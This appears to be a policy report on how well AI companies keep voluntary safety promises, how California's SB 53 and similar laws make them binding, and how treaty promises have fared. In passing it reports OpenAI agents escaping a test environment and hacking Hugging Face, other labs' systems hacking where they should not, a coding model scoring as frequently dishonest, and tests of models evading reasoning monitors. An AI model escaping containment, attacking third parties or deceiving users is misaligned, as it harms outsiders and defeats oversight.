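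The wording therefore allowed a slow start. But OpenAI closed the team without publicly saying how it would provide the rest, so the promise had lapsed by then. The company could still try to count other teams' safety work toward the promise, since it had expected many teams to contribute, but that would reinterpret the promise if the work had little to do with superintelligence.

### Testing before release

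The promise that governments would test models before release is harder to define, because people described it differently from the start. Closing the Bletchley summit in November 2023, British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models "before they are released" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). The government told the UK Parliament that it welcomed companies' "commitments" to allow such testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* later said that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised the UK's AI Safety Institute access to their latest models before release.

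The written record is much weaker. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten companies and a group of governments "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. No company promised access to any particular institute, and the only milestone was for the UK institute to have its evaluation process ready for the next generation of models.

In 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access to a model before release. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, noted in its newsletter summary of the report that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without giving the institute time to test it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to follow only American rules. People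 at other companies worried about delays and leaks of trade secrets.

The Bletchley statement gave Meta's answer some support but did not settle who should get access. In it, governments recognised a role in evaluating models "developed within their countries". On that reading, American institutions would test Meta's models and Britain would test those of London-based DeepMind. But the statement also preserved the responsibilities of governments in countries where companies deploy their models.

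Readers of the newsletter disagreed about whether anyone had broken a promise. One suspected that the "agreement" was only the vague written statement. Another found it odd that none of the companies had given that explanation when Politico asked. If the companies had privately agreed to what Sunak described, Anthropic broke that agreement with Claude 3. But Anthropic can't be shown to have broken the published statement, because it contains no promise that a company could clearly fail to keep.

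The companies' positions later shifted. According to *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025), OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with the testing institutes by September 2025, while campaigners worried about how Google released its models.

### When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe their safety tests. The company had promised this kind of information in the White House commitments, under the G7 code and at Seoul. Under the White House commitments, the most detailed of the three, reports "should include the safety evaluations conducted", the model's significant limitations and the results of adversarial tests. At Seoul, Google also promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as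 governments were involved in assessing risks. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes all three promises, and none of the quoted passages includes a deadline.

Journalists asked for the missing card, and on 2 April Google told them it was "forthcoming". A day later Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model was ready for full launch. But Google had already offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

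The first card appeared 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety. TIME reports that on 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document with specific results. Google had found "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

Whether the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card was late depends on what counts as a release. The public used the model for three weeks without the information Google had promised, so the card was late if release means public access. Under Google's reading, release means the full launch, and the card was early because Google was still describing the final version as a future product in May. The promises set no date, which gives that reading some support. But it defeats much of the purpose of a safety report, which is to inform people about a model while they decide whether and how to use it.

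In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. They made the accusation in *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the company's head and organised by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. According to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025), they asked Google to define deployment as the moment when a model becomes publicly accessible. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. The outcome counts as a reinterpretation because Google claimed full success on a narrow reading of "release".

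Google did worse on its promise to explain outsiders' involvement. The April update mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. In a background note to the letter, PauseAI accused Google of "explicitly" violating this promise and of violating the spirit of another, to assess a model's risks, including before deployment. Google eventually told TIME that the testers included the UK institute and three private groups, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It had given the UK institute the model only after releasing it to the public.

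OpenAI used similar arguments. It published its safety report on Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, 22 days after the tool's release, the same delay as Google's. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying this was "not a frontier model".

A related dispute arose in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer reasoning. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published by the Midas Project, that Google's safety framework required new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then said that it had done additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model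 card, which suggested to Gallagher that the updated Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

### The elections accord

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 technology companies signed an accord against deceptive AI content in elections, and the number later rose to 27. They made eight commitments, including detecting deceptive content, educating the public and providing "transparency to the public" about their policies. The vague wording probably helped attract such a varied group, as PBS noted at the time. The accord did not require progress reports.

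Outsiders had to ask the companies what they had done. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute at New York University, reviewed three sets of answers in the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025):

- In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner wrote to the signatories, and 85 per cent gave him some information.
- The accord's website offered to publish updates that September, and fewer than half of the companies sent one.
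- In December the Brennan Center wrote to all 27 signatories itself, and 12 replied.

Only six companies answered in all three rounds: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Several reported no progress. Across the three rounds, companies addressed an average of 66.4 per cent of the commitments.

Some answers explained very little. The social network X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, without describing what they did. Google's letter to him gave much more detail on public education, including a €25 million contribution to fact-checking, but its update for the accord's website said only that it supported media literacy efforts. The Brennan Center rated that commitment as met based on the letter, but only partly met based on the update. A company's rating could therefore depend on how fully it described its work.

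The most important ambiguity was which steps the companies had to take. Some commitments listed actions that "might" be included, while others named actions more firmly. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), an appendix on its method, explains that the centre judged the looser wording more leniently. The centre also accepted every company's account without verifying it. Of its ratings for commitments not met, 65.5 per cent went to companies that had sent no report, and the rest went to companies whose reports skipped the commitment.

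By their own accounts, many signatories therefore partly kept the accord. Companies that reported nothing did not keep their promise of transparency. They may have kept their other promises, since a company could have removed deceptive videos without telling anyone.

### xAI's three months

xAI (2025) published a draft safety framework on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. It wrote: "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." That made the new version due on 10 May. A second draft, which xAI (2025) dated 20 February, contained the same sentence, so a generous reader could have waited until 20 May.

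The new framework was dated 20 August, 102 days after the earlier deadline. In July, xAI had released Grok 4 without the usual safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Anyone could discover the missed deadline because xAI had published both the date and the draft. The company seems to have given no public explanation for the delay.

xAI said only that it "planned" to publish an "updated" version of the framework. This was weaker than a pledge to finish it, since the updated version might have been another draft. The August document was more than another draft, but it came late, so xAI partly kept its promise.

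In its February draft, xAI listed six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, with "X%" in place of each limit, and said it intended to set the limits in a future version. The August version (xAI, 2025) set no limits for those six tests. It set limits for two others: a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI also weakened some of the wording, from saying it "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent catastrophe to saying it "may notify" them if it decided this was warranted.

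xAI soon had trouble with the new limits. According to Gallagher, a week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that was dishonest 71.9 per cent of the time on MASK. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It was reinterpreting its own rule, and the argument was weak, because a coding agent that deceives its users can do more damage than a chatbot that only talks.

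xAI's reporting on outside tests was also unreliable. The Grok 4 model card, published in August, at first described tests by the UK institute. Within two days xAI had removed every mention of the institute without changing the card's date, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The card still cited "third-party testing", without naming the tester, as evidence that the model was less capable than a human professional at cyberattacks. AI Lab Watch did not know why xAI made the change.

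### Amazon's framework, published on time

Like xAI, Amazon promised at Seoul to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France" (quoted from AGORA's copy). The filename of Amazon's framework ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which suggests that staff finished it on 9 February, the day before the summit opened. METR (2025) linked to it the following month in a survey of published frameworks.

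Amazon kept its promise to publish a framework, which outsiders could check by looking for the document. The main ambiguity was how much a framework had to contain, but METR counted Amazon's and not IBM's or Samsung's. Amazon's framework set conditions for halting either development or deployment, but not both, so Amazon did not fully carry out the separate Seoul promise to stop.

Anthropic and OpenAI also had frameworks in place by the summit, but they had published their first versions in 2023, before companies were asked for one at Seoul. Amazon is a better example of a company that the deadline may have influenced, because it published its framework at the last moment. It might still have published one in 2025 without the deadline.

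### Why broken promises are easier to find

Amazon published its document on time, which gave reporters little to write about, whereas OpenAI's missing compute and Google's missing card made headlines. Suppose companies make 100 promises and keep 80. If the press covers half of the broken promises and one in 20 of the kept ones, readers will see ten stories about broken promises and four about kept ones. They might conclude that companies break 71 per cent of their promises, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

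Chance also affects which failures attract attention. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that his group was concerned about other companies too, but had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. xAI, for example, had just published its safety report on Grok 4, weeks after releasing the model.

Other failures may never become public. If Leike had stayed at OpenAI, the public might still believe that his team had received its promised fifth of the compute. Well-known cases can therefore show how promises fail, but the share of them that ended badly is a poor guide to how often companies break their promises.

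Estimating that requires choosing the promises before knowing the results. The Brennan Center did this when it wrote to every signatory of the elections accord, including those with nothing to report. The Seoul publication record also covers every signatory, and ten of the original 16 companies have published a framework.

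## What happens when a voluntary promise becomes legally binding

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, outsiders could complain, but no regulator could fine the company for breaking its promise. On 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect, giving the state the power to fine companies for breaking some of their promises.

### Companies write the rules and the state enforces them

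SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies that develop the most powerful models and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law lists the subjects to cover but leaves the thresholds, tests and safeguards to the company. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said in an interview that Forlini quotes. A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can seek it.

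SB 53 raises obligation and delegation, in the terms Abbott and colleagues used for treaties, but lets the company decide how precise its promises are. A company that promises to run a certain test on every new model risks a fine if it skips a model, but a court has much less to enforce if the company promises to run the test only "where appropriate". The EU, by contrast, set the limits itself when it replaced its car makers' voluntary pledge on emissions with a regulation.

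A company can still rewrite its framework. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and explain why it made the change, so the public may learn of a weaker rule after it takes effect. Anthropic's old voluntary policy was stricter on this point, since the company promised to publish any change before it took effect.

Lawmakers softened the bill before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, and exempted false statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. Companies send risk summaries to the state for models they use only internally, but the public can't see these summaries.

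In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to run its promised tests, outsiders notice a broken promise half the time and exposure costs the company $10 million, so it will spend up to $5 million to keep its word. Adding a $1 million fine raises that limit to $5.5 million, while the original $10 million penalty would have raised it to $10 million. Increasing the chance of exposure from 50 to 60 per cent, with no fine, raises the limit to $6 million. The law's reporting duties and whistleblower protections may therefore matter more than a single fine, although a prosecutor could count several violations.

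### New York and the European Union

New York and Illinois have since passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, makes large developers publish a framework and follow it, as SB 53 does. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

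| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What binds the company | Its own framework | Its own framework | The EU's AI Act, which a company can satisfy by following the code |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
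| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements. Signatories agree to write a safety framework for their most capable models and submit it to the Commission. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

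The EU can also impose far larger fines. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, a fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation. But the Commission has only been able to impose these fines since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet about how it will use this power.

### The missing risk tiers

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company had rated as high-risk for cyberattacks. OpenAI denied breaking the law, arguing that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work alone for long periods, but it called the framework's wording "ambiguous", according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

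In May, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It describes three tiers of increasing danger for all of these except manipulation.

The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards describing its tests of each model did not mention the tiers. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations.

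It is not clear that OpenAI broke its commitment by leaving out the tier numbers. Forlini describes the framework as a promise to assign each new model a tier in every category, but OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It promised to publish "details" of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting", but never clearly promised to publish a tier number. Manipulation has no tiers, so OpenAI could not have published a number for that category.

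For some risks, readers can work out the tier from the older framework:

| Risk | Tiers in the new framework | Equivalent in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | "High" corresponds to tier 2 and "critical" to tier 3 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Three | The same |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | None, except for AI that improves itself |

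OpenAI's description of tier 3 for cyberattacks closely follows its older definition of "critical", the rating it gave GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who compares the two documents can see that the model belongs in tier 3, so the missing tier label makes little practical difference.

Loss of control is a more serious omission. A model reaches tier 2 partly by being able to evade monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card reports tests of whether the model can do this when instructed to, but not which tier the results imply. SB 53 separately requires large developers to summarise the results of the risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks. Readers should therefore be able to find OpenAI's conclusion if it assessed the model for loss of control, and OpenAI could have said so if it decided that using the tiers was not "practicable".

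The allegation is therefore plausible for loss of control but weak for the other risks. A court would also have to decide how much freedom the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" gives the company, which none has yet done. By early December 2026, California had announced no action over the missing tiers. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena around 1 October, but the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and does not mention the missing tiers.

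### What California's suit rests on

In the best known of those incidents, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and spent about two and a half days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state's central allegation was that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it.

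The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws and not SB 53. They are the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. SB 53 could still play a part in the case because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

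The first claim depends partly on OpenAI's assurances. According to the complaint, the company told the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw its experiments. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also accuses the company of failing to follow "its own internal policies". For this claim, a broken policy is evidence that OpenAI's public statements were misleading. Under SB 53, failing to follow a published framework would be a violation by itself.

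California's nuisance claim is that the testing endangered other people's computer systems, which the state could argue even if OpenAI had never said anything about safety. The suit is therefore partly an attempt to enforce the company's promises and partly an ordinary claim about dangerous conduct.

SB 53 may also have been a poor fit for the July attack. Lawmakers had limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and the models were in testing during the attack. A company that writes its own rules can leave out much of its riskiest work. OpenAI's framework mainly covers models it has released, and internal use only "in some cases".

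California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the state proved 200 violations against both named defendants, the penalties would total $1 million. A court may count repeated statements or affected customers separately, which would make that total easier to reach. The order to change its practices could cost OpenAI more than the penalties.

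OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI developer has found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. OpenAI's complaint about unequal treatment is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the allegation that the company misdescribed its own precautions. No court has ruled on either claim.

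### When a misleading statement is already illegal

Long before SB 53, a company could face a lawsuit for misleading people about its conduct. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike under the same Unfair Competition Law. Nike had responded to criticism of its suppliers' factories with letters and press releases claiming that workers were paid lawfully and protected from abuse. The company argued that it was taking part in a public debate and that its statements were protected by the constitutional right to free speech.

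The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 against Nike in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). It held that Nike's statements were commercial speech because the company was describing its own business to potential customers, so state law could punish them if they were false or misleading. The courts never decided whether they were. Nike settled the following year and agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories.

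Investors can also sue under securities law if they lose money because a company misled them, but they have had difficulty using such suits to enforce ethical codes. Hewlett-Packard shareholders sued after the chief executive resigned for violating a code of conduct that the company had promoted. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected their claim, holding that such a code expresses aspirations, so breaking it did not make the company's earlier statements about it false.

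These cases suggest which AI promises a court might enforce. A company takes much more legal risk by saying "We monitor every test," which describes current practice and can be proven false, than by saying "We aim to develop AI responsibly." A promise about the future falls in between, because a company that sincerely meant to keep it and later changed its mind may not have deceived anyone. Google's removal of its weapons pledge would be hard to challenge as deceptive unless the company had been breaking the pledge while it was in effect.

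A regulator can also turn a promise into a binding agreement. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did this in 2025 when he allowed OpenAI to restructure, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by POLITICO. OpenAI agreed to security commitments that included an internal committee to review each model. Bonta had leverage because OpenAI needed his consent to restructure. Regulators rarely have that leverage when a company is only posting a policy online.

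### Whether legal force makes companies promise less

A common objection to laws like SB 53 is that companies will promise less if breaking a promise can lead to a fine. Nike's behaviour gives this some support. After the 2002 ruling, it withheld its next public corporate responsibility report, citing the legal risk. It resumed reporting in 2005.

OpenAI's two frameworks allow a more direct comparison, since one is its legal framework and the other is voluntary:

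| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach, which may go beyond the law | To meet "baseline legal requirements" |
| Stopping development | Halt at "critical" until OpenAI has set a standard for safeguards | No explicit duty to halt |
| Release | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise severe harm | No release if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
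| Less careful rivals | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, on certain conditions | No such clause |
| Manipulation and loss of control | Not among the main categories | Both covered, but without firm tiers |

The best evidence for the objection is that OpenAI did not promise in the legal document to stop developing a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It wrote only that it may approve continued development if the risk is acceptable. It also promised only "appropriate" safeguards, without listing them for each tier. The law did not require it to be so vague. A framework dated November 2025 on METR's website uses the same four risk categories, but it describes the safeguards required at each tier and estimates when models may reach the higher ones.

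However, the legal document covers more kinds of risk than the voluntary framework. Marchetti points out in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* that OpenAI had dropped manipulation from the voluntary framework's main categories in April 2025. The EU's code requires signatories to consider manipulation and loss of control, and the legal document includes both. OpenAI's commitments on them are weak, but the Midas Project and regulators can now ask the company about them.

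The timing is also evidence against blaming the law for every weak promise. OpenAI replaced its fixed limits with a judgement about safeguards five months before California's governor signed SB 53, and Anthropic added its clause on less careful rivals a year before the signing. Both companies were evidently willing to loosen their promises without the threat of a fine.

Keeping two documents lets a company limit its legal exposure without deleting its more ambitious promises. Anthropic also has two, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and a compliance framework that it published in December 2025. The risk is that readers will assume the state can enforce everything in both. The boundary between OpenAI's legal and voluntary commitments is unclear because the company wrote that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". California could argue that this statement makes parts of the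 voluntary framework relevant to whether OpenAI followed the legal one. Even if that argument fails, a false statement about the voluntary framework could be deceptive under consumer law.

In August 2026, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, after backing laws with stronger requirements in New York and Illinois, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This suggests that companies don't always want their binding promises to be as weak as possible. But a law that binds every large developer makes it less of a competitive disadvantage to be more careful than a rival, and a company with a big compliance staff can handle new rules more easily than a small one. OpenAI may also expect states to act anyway and prefer to influence what they require.

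Companies have kept making voluntary promises since some became enforceable, which weakens the objection. After the summer's hacking incidents, major AI companies signed a new agreement organised by the White House to develop AI responsibly, which NPR describes as non-binding. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, noted reports that the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, was stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers at the time. If the companies misdescribe what they do when publicising the agreement, consumer law may apply to those statements even though nobody can enforce the agreement itself.

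## Treaty promises that were left unfulfilled

Most treaties have much weaker enforcement than California's law on safety frameworks, so they are a good test of how much legally binding commitments achieve with little enforcement.

### What 82 studies found

The broadest evidence comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They screened 24,096 records for studies that measured the effects of treaties among three or more countries. They found 224, of which 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically. Those 82 studies contained 199 estimates and covered 53 treaties.

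Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security had no significant effect in the intended direction.

Hoffman and colleagues also compared four treaty features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that enforcement meant a specific consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose. Examples include financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty body.

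The finding on transparency counts against Chayes and Chayes, who expected transparency alone to help considerably. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without a formal enforcement mechanism, perhaps because countries can retaliate with tariffs of their own. Similar retaliation would not help enforce a human rights treaty, because a government gains nothing by mistreating prisoners in response to another state doing so.

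The review's measure of success is hard to interpret. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade, the researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A treaty estimated to cut pollution by 2 per cent, with a standard error of half a percentage point, would have a Z-statistic of 4. A treaty estimated to cut pollution by 20 per cent, with a standard error of 15 points, would have a Z-statistic of only 1.3, even though its estimated benefit is ten times as large. The pooled scores therefore measure how clearly researchers could detect effects, and they can't be converted into lives saved or emissions cut.

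An average can also hide individual successes. The International Science Council notes that many consider the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer the most effective environmental agreement, and cites models estimating that it will prevent about two million skin cancers a year by 2030. This success is still open to the objection from Downs and colleagues that most of the cuts came before states ratified the treaty.

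States choose which treaties to join, which makes it hard to measure a treaty's effects. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more harm than any other treaty, including increases in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards because they face few consequences for breaking them. But according to Washington Monthly, the political scientist Yonatan Lupu had already argued that the link between human rights treaties and abuses probably reflects which states join rather than the treaties' effects.

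Individual studies of the children's convention also disagree. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* notes that Simmons found a weakly significant improvement in measles vaccination after ratification, but none for another childhood vaccine. Chilton and Posner (2018) argue in *Treaties and Human Rights* that some apparent improvements after ratification may come from long-term trends that would have continued anyway.

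The same caution applies to enforcement. The review's published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, listed enforcement as a comparison to make, so the researchers did not just find it by searching their data for patterns. But Poirier's later definition of enforcement is narrower than the plan's, which included "naming and shaming" among its examples. States may also accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep, in which case adding penalties to other treaties would help less than the review suggests.

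In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman wrote that studies found much smaller effects when they measured from a treaty's ratification, and none when they measured from its entry into force. He and his colleagues think that negotiating and signing a treaty may change governments' behaviour more than the later steps that make it legally binding. The timing of the measurements could also explain the result. If a government changes its conduct when it signs, a study that measures from two years later counts the improvement as part of the "before" period and finds no effect.

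The review compared treaties, which are legally binding, so it can't show whether non-binding promises do better or worse. It does show that making a promise binding is not enough to ensure it is kept. Individual treaties show more clearly how a binding promise can fail, often because of a choice the drafters made.

### An army to be agreed later

The founders of the United Nations wanted its Security Council to have military forces available, but they did not settle who would supply them. In Article 43 of the UN Charter, members promised to provide forces under special agreements, which were to be "negotiated as soon as possible on the initiative of the Security Council".

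Work began on time in February 1946, when the Council gave the task to its Military Staff Committee, made up of the military chiefs of the five permanent members. A year later the Council asked for basic principles by 30 April 1947, and the committee delivered its report on that date. The committee had agreed on 25 of 41 draft articles, according to *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter* (Levin, 2024).

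The committee split over what each permanent member should contribute. The Soviet Union wanted contributions of equal size and composition, with exceptions only by special decision. The United States, Britain, France and China wanted "comparable" contributions, which could differ widely in their mix of land, sea and air forces. If one country could spare ten warships and another only two, the Soviet rule would normally have limited both to two. According to the United Nations' official record of practice, *Article 43*, the Council also failed to agree on this point and never took up the other disputed articles before its discussion ended on 15 July 1947. No country has signed an Article 43 agreement.

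In *The Origins of the Soviet-American Conflict Over United Nations Peacekeeping*, Geib (1974) traces the deadlock to different fears about sovereignty. Soviet leaders remembered German invasions and the Western intervention after their revolution, and unlike the United States, they could not count on a friendly majority in the UN.

Soviet–American distrust can't be the whole explanation, because the Council again did nothing about Article 43 after the Cold War ended. In the 1990s Russia and at least five other countries supported carrying it out, and the UN Secretary-General listed it as an option, but the United States and Britain were hesitant. Levin mentions another explanation, that governments did not want to give up control of their armed forces.

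By then the Council also had a substitute for Article 43 forces. It had authorised coalitions of willing states to fight in Korea and Kuwait, as it later did in Libya, and it staffed peacekeeping missions with troops that states volunteered. As a stopgap, Article 106 of the Charter required the permanent members to consult one another about joint action until Article 43 agreements came into force. Each permanent member could reject an agreement it disliked and still use force with the Council's approval.

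*Research note on the UN Charter*, a short history that van der Merwe and Hadshar wrote with future AI agreements in mind, says the Military Staff Committee was effectively defunct by 1948. The committee still meets, 33 times in 2023 by Levin's count, but a committee's survival is poor evidence that anyone is carrying out the promise behind it.

### A conference placed on the agenda

Many smaller countries objected to the permanent members' veto when they negotiated the UN Charter in 1945. Article 109 gave them the prospect of a later conference to review the whole document. Calling one normally required the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council (since raised to nine). If no conference had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, paragraph 3 required the proposal to go on that session's agenda, where a simple majority of the Assembly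 and seven votes in the Council would be enough.

The Assembly did this in 1955. It even decided to hold a conference, but only "at an appropriate time", and it created a committee to work out when. The Security Council concurred. The committee repeatedly put off a decision, and the conference has never met.

Paragraph 3 specified the date and the votes precisely, and UN members did everything it required. The drafters had also specified the agenda item precisely, but they had not promised a conference or any change to the veto. The Assembly's own decision to hold a conference has lapsed.

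A conference might have achieved little anyway, because any amendment it proposed would still have needed ratification by all five permanent members, so each could have protected its veto. Members also found they could change less contentious parts of the Charter without a conference. In 1965, amendments enlarged the Security Council from 11 members to 15 and the Economic and Social Council from 18 to 27, so countries that mainly wanted more seats had less reason to keep pressing for a full review.

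### A duty to negotiate in good faith

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being and bars all other members from having them. In Article VI, each member "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. Several countries without nuclear weapons had wanted the treaty to name specific steps, such as a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States and the Soviet Union preferred general wording.

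The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads in 1970 and about 70,000 in 1986. The number has since fallen to roughly 12,000. Washington and Moscow negotiated several treaties, but New START, the last one limiting their long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. No talks on eliminating nuclear weapons have come close to succeeding.

Whether the nuclear powers have broken Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty depends partly on whether it obliges them only to negotiate disarmament or also to achieve it. In a non-binding opinion in 1996, the International Court of Justice found unanimously that they must also bring the negotiations "to a conclusion". The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, later sued Britain under Article VI. In 2016 the judges split eight to eight, and the court's president used his casting vote to dismiss the case before the court considered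 how Britain had negotiated.

The large cuts since 1986 came as the Cold War ended, when both sides had strong financial and security reasons to make them, so they don't show that the promise worked either.

The same treaty contains a promise to negotiate that members kept much better. Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections under agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The original members had to start negotiations within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and bring the agreements into effect within 18 months of starting. Many countries were years late, but almost all now have an agreement.

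The dates may have helped, but the tasks were also very different. The agency had a standard text by 1971, and a country could sign it without waiting for its neighbours. Disarmament required rivals to give up weapons together and trust one another's word. The nuclear powers also wanted the inspections, whereas Article VI meant giving something up.

The nuclear-armed members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had even less to lose from delaying disarmament after 1995. The treaty's initial term was 25 years, which gave members without nuclear weapons a chance to demand more in return for renewing it. Those members won a set of political promises, including one to conclude a test ban by 1996, but they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely without a date for disarmament.

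### Assurances to Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had sent all the warheads to Russia by mid-1996.

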